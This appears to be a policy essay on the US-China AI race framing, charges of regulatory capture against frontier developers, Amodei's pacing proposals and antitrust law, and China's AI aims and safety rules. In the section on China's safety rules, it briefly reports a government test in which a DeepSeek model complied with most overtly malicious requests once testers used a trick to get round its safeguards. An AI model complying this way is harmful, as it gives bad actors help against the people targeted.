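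Recent American policy has roughly followed this course. Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but used it to justify removing rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, praised Trump for revoking President Biden's executive order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

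People clearly used the same premise to support opposite policies, but it is less certain that safety advocates made it more influential. Mark Zuckerberg had already warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead, and defence officials were making their own version of the argument by 2019. The race framing might have become just as influential if safety advocates had never used it.

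### What the critics have to answer

If China is determined to build superintelligence, restraint in American speeches will not dissuade it and may leave the United States less prepared. Uncertainty can also be dangerous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greater risk lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable.

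This is a good reply to anyone who wants governments to stop watching or discussing Chinese AI, but a weaker one to Rendall and colleagues, who want the United States to do more safety research both alone and with others. A government can follow a rival's progress closely without saying that only one side can win.

Advocates also say that security language got them a hearing when other arguments had failed. Sacks of New America told Transformer it was an open secret that people in Washington could get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Biden's executive order supports part of this claim, because its reporting requirement for developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a national security law from 1950. The requirement lasted only fifteen months, but earlier appeals had obtained less from the federal government. It is impossible to know whether different language would have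 achieved as much.

The order's legal basis was national security, though, and advocates can appeal to national security without claiming that America must reach superintelligence first. They can warn officials about stolen model weights, AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape control. Abiri makes this kind of appeal, as do Rendall and colleagues, by arguing that restraint serves the national interest. Their objections apply to advocates who tell officials to adopt a safety measure because it helps to beat China, since those officials then have a reason to drop the measure if they become convinced that it doesn't help.

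## Two accounts of regulatory capture and who benefits

Frontier developers also use the race argument, and they have far more money at stake than the advocates who borrow it. Critics accuse them of regulatory capture in two opposing ways. Some think leading developers want safety rules because rules keep rivals out. Others think developers use the race and the language of safety to avoid binding rules and win government support. A strict law would seem to confirm the first suspicion, and the absence of one would seem to confirm the second, so neither outcome is strong evidence for either account unless the critics say in advance what they expect to see.

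### Rules that keep rivals out

Critics' favourite comparison comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. The two groups did not need to meet to help keep the bans in place. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep them, and the bootleggers had money to reward politicians who did.

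Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, applied the idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government approved a few AI suppliers and protected them from startups and open-source software. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest American banks grew bigger.

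In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He feared that rules would wipe out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and leave a few companies in control of AI.

In October 2025, White House AI advisor David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he thought were hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole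 industry.

These accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, and LeCun worked for a company that was then releasing its main models as open weights. Those interests do not make them wrong, just as Anthropic's possible gain from a rule does not prove that it supports the rule for that reason.

Economists call the underlying strategy raising rivals' costs, and Steven Salop and David Scheffman set it out in 1983. A dominant company can profit from a cost that it also has to pay if the cost hurts its rivals more and so lets the company charge higher prices. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a coal case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, shows how this might work. A small mining company claimed that the union and the large operators had agreed to impose high wages on the whole industry. Large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton,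 so high wages would hurt them less.

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson applied similar reasoning to AI in a September 2026 column for Townhall. He argued that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit while a startup cannot, but that legal liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude had written almost all of the column, which gives the wrong day for a key post by Sacks. Its factual claims therefore need checking against other sources, but its economic argument does not depend on them.

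### What a fixed cost does to large and small developers

As an invented example, suppose three developers each charge $200 a year for a subscription. A new rule costs each developer $20 million a year in audits and paperwork, regardless of its size.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost per subscription | Share of revenue if the rule covers everyone | Share of revenue if it starts at $500 million |
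|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $0.20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mid-sized | $600 million | $6.67 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small | $100 million | $40 | 20% | 0% |

If the rule covers everyone, the small developer has to raise its price sharply or leave the market. The large developer has 100 million subscribers. If weaker competition lets it charge each of them $1 more without losing any, it earns an extra $100 million, pays $20 million and ends up $80 million ahead. If prices stay the same, it loses $20 million. It gains from the rule only if it can raise its price by more than 20 cents.

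With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, the small developer pays nothing and can keep its price at $200, which makes it harder for the large one to raise its own. But a developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on a cost equal to 4 per cent of its revenue. The threshold protects startups but still burdens mid-sized companies, which may be the most serious challengers. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

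Real proposals do contain size thresholds. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, sets a higher threshold for its heaviest duty, continuous assessment by licensed private organisations. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, that duty would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Laws like these exempt companies below the threshold, whereas Erickson's column assumes that a size threshold is a hurdle that Anthropic clears and startups do not.

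Few estimates of compliance costs have been published, and the best known concern business applications, not frontier models. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS and colleagues estimated that a provider of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act, used the study to warn that a firm with €10 million in turnover could face costs of up to €400,000 and lose 40 per cent of its profit. That assumes the firm makes a profit of €1 million, has no existing quality system and bears the full set-up cost in the first year. In later years, it would lose about 7 per cent of its profit.

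The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If this is right, the contract costs $200 million a year. That would be 40 per cent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold and 4 per cent for one at the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold. But companies at either threshold do not have to buy evaluation on that scale, and a smaller developer would presumably need less.

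Long waits for assessment can be a bigger obstacle for companies than the cost. Amuse on X warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could keep companies out of the market as effectively as a ban. In August 2026 Sacks made a similar complaint about a proposed "FINRA for AI", named after the body that supervises American brokerage firms. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that China would win and the arrangement would become "pure regulatory capture".

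Those two predictions are hard to reconcile. If queues slow only the most advanced models, the leading developers lose ground to their challengers. They gain only if the challengers also have to wait, or have to wait longer. Amodei says Anthropic has asked for frontier models to be tested more rigorously than models behind the frontier. That approach would favour the challengers if the agency kept to it.

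Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, doubts that such limits are enough. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that even regulation aimed only at frontier developers lets companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut out competitors. An agency could also lower its thresholds once it exists. This is a reasonable worry about the future, but it isn't evidence that today's thresholds shut anyone out.

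The fixed-cost argument fits Meta poorly. Erickson's column calls Meta the competitor most exposed to Anthropic's proposals, but also puts its profit last year at over $60 billion, so it could afford any plausible audit. Open weights provide a better argument, because a developer cannot withdraw a model it has published or monitor its use. A rule that required either would hurt Meta's open models far more than Anthropic's closed ones. The rule might still be justified, depending on how dangerous the open models were.

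### The cartel charge against "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is the main test case because it asks competitors to limit how fast they improve their products. Its plan has three parts: third-party evaluators inside each frontier developer, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this commitment lets others check what Anthropic does without slowing it down.

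Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver. In the passage Erickson quotes, Amodei says more mildly that it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

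Sacks replied the next day. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He denied that slowing down required suspending antitrust law, and accused them of wanting to "form a cartel". He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He argued that both companies already had good commercial reasons to slow down, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability and customers prefer predictable models. If they refused to slow down without their preferred rules, he would conclude that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

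#### The legal problem

Sacks is right that a company can delay its own model without an antitrust exemption. But he also told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and agreeing is what creates the legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a pacing pact as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. That would raise serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing protections for joint research cover such pacts only in part.

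The worry about antitrust law is also older than the essay. Felstead (2026) discussed it in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described similar concerns inside the developers. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities, also names antitrust law as an obstacle. Officials have added to the uncertainty. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies that later asked for comments on a replacement had not issued one.

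A real legal obstacle to safety talks does not justify a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and propose another way to structure the talks. A narrow permission could let companies discuss tests, security and delays to training while still forbidding talk of prices or customers. If a company refused such a limit, its safety motive would be harder to believe.

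#### Why one company might not slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the standard reply to Sacks. For example, suppose two developers each value their position at 10 points if both race and at 11 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gets 6 and the other gets 13. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, because 13 is more than 11 and 10 is more than 6. So both race and end up with 10, although both would prefer 11.

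This explains why a developer might sincerely want a binding agreement before it slows down, but it describes a cartel equally well. The extra point could come from a lower risk of catastrophe, or from cheaper research and less pressure to compete. In either case, each company wants the others held to the deal, so an observer cannot infer a company's motive from its wish for coordination.

The treatment of companies outside the agreement is more informative. A cartel breaks down if outsiders can catch up and take its customers, so its members need to hold outsiders back. Amodei told Baker that Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the very best models and leave challengers, including developers of open-weight models, free to catch up. He said this would hurt the leading developers' business interests. In his essay, though, he promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial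 advantage". Both statements can be true if he means that the leaders would keep their positions relative to each other while losing ground to companies behind them, but the essay's wording leaves him open to criticism.

Other parts of the plan would hold back Chinese challengers to the leading American AI companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter chip controls on China and measures against unauthorised distillation of frontier models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* newspaper accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". The measures also have a security purpose, and anyone who shares Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments would support them even if Anthropic earned nothing from them.

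#### What Anthropic did next

At the end of November, Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. This is what one would expect from the prisoner's dilemma.

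The delay is better evidence than a speech because Anthropic probably lost something by waiting. The evidence is still ambiguous, since Sacks had already argued that slowing down could be good business, and six weeks is short compared with the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added proposals for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the laws would bind only frontier developers and let regulators block a model's release, training run or internal use. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessors to help build the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic's own policy currently requires a 14-day wait, so the law would slow the company further.

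Amodei also opposed broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey AI rules. His position on liability answers Sacks's complaint about an approval process that replaces product liability. It also weakens Erickson's contrast between audits and liability, since Amodei now asks for both. The threat of liability alone might not make a small company careful, because it might be unable to pay for a disaster it caused.

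*Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) reports that within three days of the first essay, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The article answers his question with Stigler's theory of regulation. Suspicion also came from the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was a fool to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

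### Race and safety talk that keeps rules away

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is much less worried about too many rules. In its 2025 account of the "AI arms race 2.0", it argues that the race framing helps American AI companies by making calls for accountability look like threats to the national interest and by giving governments a reason to fund and protect the companies. Eventually, officials may treat a company as too strategically important to fail.

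AI Now traces this use of the race argument back to the mid-2010s. Opponents of a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill all warned about competition with China. Congress enacted neither the data protection law nor the accountability bill, and passed only minor parts of the antitrust package. Each proposal also had other opponents and problems, so it is unclear whether the warnings about China defeated them.

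According to AI Now, companies in the newer version of the race want investment, subsidies and help with infrastructure from the state, as well as to be left alone. The Biden administration's plans resembled OpenAI's lobbying platform, which accepted a few conditions, such as using renewable energy and meeting security standards. AI Now also reports that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if it did not get enough support. The Trump administration kept the support but dropped the conditions.

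Copyright is a particularly clear example. OpenAI argued that national security required the government to let AI developers train on copyrighted work under a broad reading of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Winning that argument would save the company a great deal of money. There could also be a real security concern if Chinese developers used the same material freely, but copyright holders would lose money under the policy, and presenting it as a security measure makes their losses easier to overlook.

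Several companies also moved closer to the military. OpenAI changed its usage policy in January 2024 to allow some military work. Meta offered its Llama models to American national security agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. AI Now places Amodei in the same trend because he cited the threat of authoritarian military dominance as a reason to speed up American leadership.

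AI Now names Sacks among the industry figures who took important government posts, along with Michael Kratsios, formerly of Scale AI, and Jacob Helberg of Palantir, a defence software company. Sacks accuses Anthropic of capturing regulators, but AI Now treats him as an example of the industry's influence over government. By the standard that Carpenter and Moss propose, neither Sacks's former job nor Anthropic's support for SB 53 proves capture.

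The race has hurt some companies. Export controls closed off a large market to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, and to the cloud company Oracle. AI Now calls the race a "double-edged sword" for such firms. Nvidia has responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should build its own AI on its own infrastructure, which would create new customers for its chips. If companies fully controlled the race argument, it would probably not have led to a policy that cost one of the largest of them so many sales, so officials evidently have aims of their own.

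#### How safety practices can stand in for law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technical measures companies present as protective can also weaken regulation, and they distinguish two ways this can happen.

One is avoidance, in which a company uses a technique that puts its activity outside an existing law. For example, it might train a model on synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, and argue that privacy law does not apply because the data describe no real person. If the synthetic records still reveal something about the people in the original data, those people lose a legal protection and have less privacy than the company claims.

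The other route, a form of agenda-setting, is to change what regulators ask for. Companies design safety evaluations, alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as its developer intends) and rules for releasing models. Officials who lack their own expertise may adopt these practices as the standard. The company then passes a test it helped to write, and alternatives such as a ban on certain uses get less attention.

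Yew and Judge's argument covers what these technologies can do, but does not establish how often companies adopt them for this purpose. A good evaluation can also give lawmakers something precise to require. The important questions are who sets the passing mark and what happens to a model that fails.

AI Central also raises the possibility that developers could use shared safety standards against each other. A company that helps set the threshold for releasing a type of model also influences when its competitors can release theirs. AI Central points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of organisations exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Restricting a powerful hacking tool to defenders is sensible if the danger is real, but it also gives those organisations an advantage over companies that Anthropic leaves out.

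#### Safety advocates who want stricter rules

Some critics of weak rules agree with Amodei about the danger. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports many of Amodei's proposals but doubts they would have enough force. He does not know how a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they wanted to. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. He also thinks developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

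David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes a similar complaint about enforcement in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator who can publish a damaging report but cannot impose a fine has to hope that customers, investors or politicians will react.

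This was a strong objection to the September plan's voluntary first step. It applies less to the November proposals, which would give regulators power to block models and are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wants only voluntary standards. Anthropic had already moved in this direction in June, when Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were too slow for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research. A company can still ask for strict rules in an essay and weaker ones in private meetings, so its work on bills deserves more weight.

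### Sincere fear and self-interest

Companies often answer both accusations by insisting that their fears are real. Outsiders have some reason to believe this about Anthropic. After Sacks's attack in October 2025, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is an informed impression, based on years of listening to corporate claims. Some of the pressure to slow down also came from employees. OpenAI researchers had signed a "Pacing the Frontier" petition by July 2026, weeks before Amodei's essay.

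Sincerity does not settle the dispute, however, because a bootlegger could also be a devout Baptist who believes in the rule he profits from. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but thinks their work makes matters worse. In his view, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build powerful AI, because it builds such AI itself while presenting safety as a problem it can solve. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf notes elsewhere that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

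A sincere executive may also find it easy to believe whatever helps the company. An executive who thinks a careful developer must stay at the frontier will see each new model as good for safety and oppose rules that threaten the company's position. The company could then set the agenda without meaning to, so officials have good reason to seek advice from people who own no shares in it, even if its staff are honest.

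Both accounts can be partly true, of different companies or of the same company on different bills. A developer might support an expensive audit that burdens its rivals and also lobby for preemption to escape a stricter state law. The table's row on public money draws on Stigler's point that established firms often prefer barriers to entry over subsidies. The table also has a column for developers who mainly fear the risk, because that explanation could fit many of the same facts.

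| Evidence | If developers want rules that keep rivals out | If developers use race and safety talk to avoid rules | If developers mainly fear the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying positions | Support for costly licences and audits; resistance to exemptions for smaller rivals | Support for voluntary standards and preemption; warnings about China when a binding rule is close to passing | Support for binding rules that fall hardest on themselves, in private as well as in public |
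| Final laws | High fixed costs, low thresholds and tight limits on open-weight models | Few binding duties, weak penalties and no power to block a model | Enforceable duties on the most capable models and lighter ones on the rest |
| Market entry | Fewer new developers after a rule takes effect, with the largest drop among those it covers | Little change caused by safety rules, though state support may strengthen the leaders | Little change for small developers; challengers gain on the leaders |
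| Public money | Less interest in subsidies open to newcomers than in barriers to entry | Large contracts, subsidies and infrastructure help for leading developers, with few safety conditions | Money for independent testing and safety research, and acceptance of safety conditions on other support |

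## Whether the United States and China are racing for the same goal

Most race arguments depend on the assumption that China, like the leading American developers, wants to build AGI first. If the Chinese government mainly wants to use AI in factories and hospitals, an American slowdown at the frontier would harm the United States less than those arguments imply. The word "race" covers at least three contests, and a country could be in one but not the others.

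| Contest | What would show that a country is in it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Building AGI first | The state steers money and scarce chips to a few developers, keeps their methods secret and names AGI as an urgent goal | Developers publish their best models; the state spreads chips and money over many uses |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Adoption targets, cheap models, exports of chips and software | The state funds frontier research and pays little attention to its use |
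| Military advantage | Armed forces buy AI, reorganise around it and test autonomous weapons | Governments accept limits on military AI that outsiders can check |

Only the first contest has anything like a finish line. Two countries can both gain from using AI in their economies, and a military contest can go on for decades without a winner.

### What China's government and companies want

The clearest recent statement of China's official priorities is the "AI Plus" policy, which its State Council issued in August 2025. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, across fields such as industry, science, consumer goods and public services. It is unclear how officials will measure that rate, but the targets are clearly for adoption. Xi Jinping also stressed applications when he addressed the Politburo about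 AI in April 2025.

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, appears in official documents. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to its development, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month. But the term can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. The same sentence can therefore look like a bid for superintelligence or like industrial policy, depending on the translation.

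China specialists disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in 2025 that American officials had built their policy on a supposed contest for AGI without studying what Chinese companies were doing. He thought officials in Beijing knew of the American idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who work from Chinese-language sources, are more inclined to think that China is pursuing AGI. In a 2025 study of Wuhan with Daniel Chou, they described a route to AGI that relies less on ever-larger language models and more on AI that learns by operating in industry and city life. If they are right, the AI Plus targets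 could be part of an AGI strategy that analysts would miss if they looked only for giant training runs.

Rendall and colleagues are closer to Triolo's view. They find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This finding is limited to public behaviour, and a government would not announce a secret programme. But a very large programme would need chips, electricity and well-known researchers, all of which are hard to hide completely.

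Some Chinese companies are much more explicit about pursuing AGI than their government is. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further in September 2025 and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. These statements are the best evidence against the view that Americans invented the AGI race, but they are evidence only about companies. DeepSeek has also published the weights of its leading models, which would be strange if Liang expected to gain decisive power by being the only one to have them. However, a company that is behind may publish its models to win users and then stop once it leads.

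#### Money and chips

Chinese spending on AI looks modest for a country racing to build it. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. In January 2025 the Chinese state set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), which is a large sum for startups but would not pay for frontier data centres on the American scale.

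Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese firms' orders when chips are available are therefore better evidence of their ambition. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there had been "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said Chinese firms were trying to build their own supply and were probably many years behind.

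A country that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first to build it would win, would buy every chip it was offered. Turning down H200s to support domestic suppliers makes more sense for a country that expects a long industrial contest. But Bessent has a stake in the matter, and Chinese developers have had other ways to get computing power. Four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent advanced chips, and investigators were looking into alleged smuggling.

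#### Military use

Triolo wrote that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with "little or no links to China's military". That may be true of the developers, but it is little guide to the army's use of AI, because an army can use a published model without any link to the company that made it. By 2024 the Chinese armed forces were already putting AI into air defence and using language models in operations to influence opinion abroad, according to Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*. Reuters reported in October 2025 that army procurement notices named DeepSeek and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle running on its technology.

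The United States is in this contest too. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US defence department, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Neither country needs AGI for this, so military purchases are poor evidence that either is racing to build it.

### What the US government means by winning

In the introduction to its July 2025 strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan covers faster innovation, more data centres and power, and diplomacy, including exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. David Sacks, while at the White House, similarly described winning as a matter of how much of the world uses American technology.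 This is a contest for market share, which a country could win without ever building AGI. A country that did build AGI could still lose the contest if its products cost too much.

The language of 2026 sounds more like a race to superintelligence in large part because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for artificial intelligence in general. When Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", he may have meant the billions of automated scientists that Aschenbrenner describes, or just today's AI industry. Bessent gave a more specific reason for staying ahead that day. He said that attacks using AI came from Chinese models and that American labs at the frontier were the best defence. That is an argument for keeping a permanent lead in cybersecurity rather than for reaching a particular goal first.

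American companies are the clearest participants in a race to AGI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all openly aim to build AGI or superintelligence, and they compete with one another at least as directly as with anyone in China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, but federal policy has mostly helped the companies go faster without adopting their goal.

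### How far apart the two countries are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published one of the better-documented measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models in January 2026. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index, then measures how long Chinese developers take to match each score an American model has reached. Since 2023 the delay had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months is almost the same.

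Both figures cover only models that developers have released or discussed in public. If American companies keep stronger models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than either figure. Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. Neither figure measures chips, where Bessent's "many years" applies, or how widely businesses use AI.

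A seven-month gap between the best American and Chinese models does not prove that China is racing for AGI. Companies that make generic drugs follow closely behind the inventors because copying a proven product is cheap and customers want it. A Chinese developer that sells software to factories has the same reason to match last year's best American model. Nor would a three-year gap have shown that China lacked interest in AGI, since a country can try hard and fail for lack of chips. The way Chinese developers use their scarce chips is better evidence of their goals than the capability of their models.

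### China's safety rules and its diplomacy

China's government delays its own companies' AI products, which it would be unlikely to do if it had decided to put reaching AGI above everything else. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments, and this kind of review delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot. In September 2025, China began requiring labels on AI-generated content, and a national standards body published the second version of a safety framework that discusses loss of human control over AI.

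These rules are weaker evidence of caution about AGI than they first appear. The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public and exempt companies' internal research and development, so a developer could train a far more capable system without triggering them. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The safety framework is guidance, with no penalties. As for dangerous uses, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that one of them complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The testers worked for a rival government, but bias alone can't easily explain a gap that large.

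AI safety research in China has official support but, at least until recently, little money. Corvino and Li noted that the Communist Party's leadership called in July 2024 for a system of AI safety oversight, but that dedicated funding for safety research remained weak. At a closed meeting that Triolo attended during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, China presented a network of organisations that test models as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

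Corvino and Li also surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. The survey gives a rare view of opinion among people likely to become influential. About 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. But only 17 per cent thought AI could threaten human existence, and more opposed a six-month worldwide pause (43 per cent) than supported one (35 per cent). Some students may have been careful about what they said, because they had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid and the answers on regulation and cooperation matched official policy.

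Abroad, China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated the position on the UN on 28 September 2026 and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. China has many supporters at the UN and would gain influence from such an arrangement, but its concern about safety may still be sincere. The American action plan instead called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

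### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, but they did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, so the two governments handled AI through their economic officials.

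Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to set up both the channel and a continuing dialogue. The two governments described the substance similarly but used different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, which *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) states as fact. China's foreign ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times).

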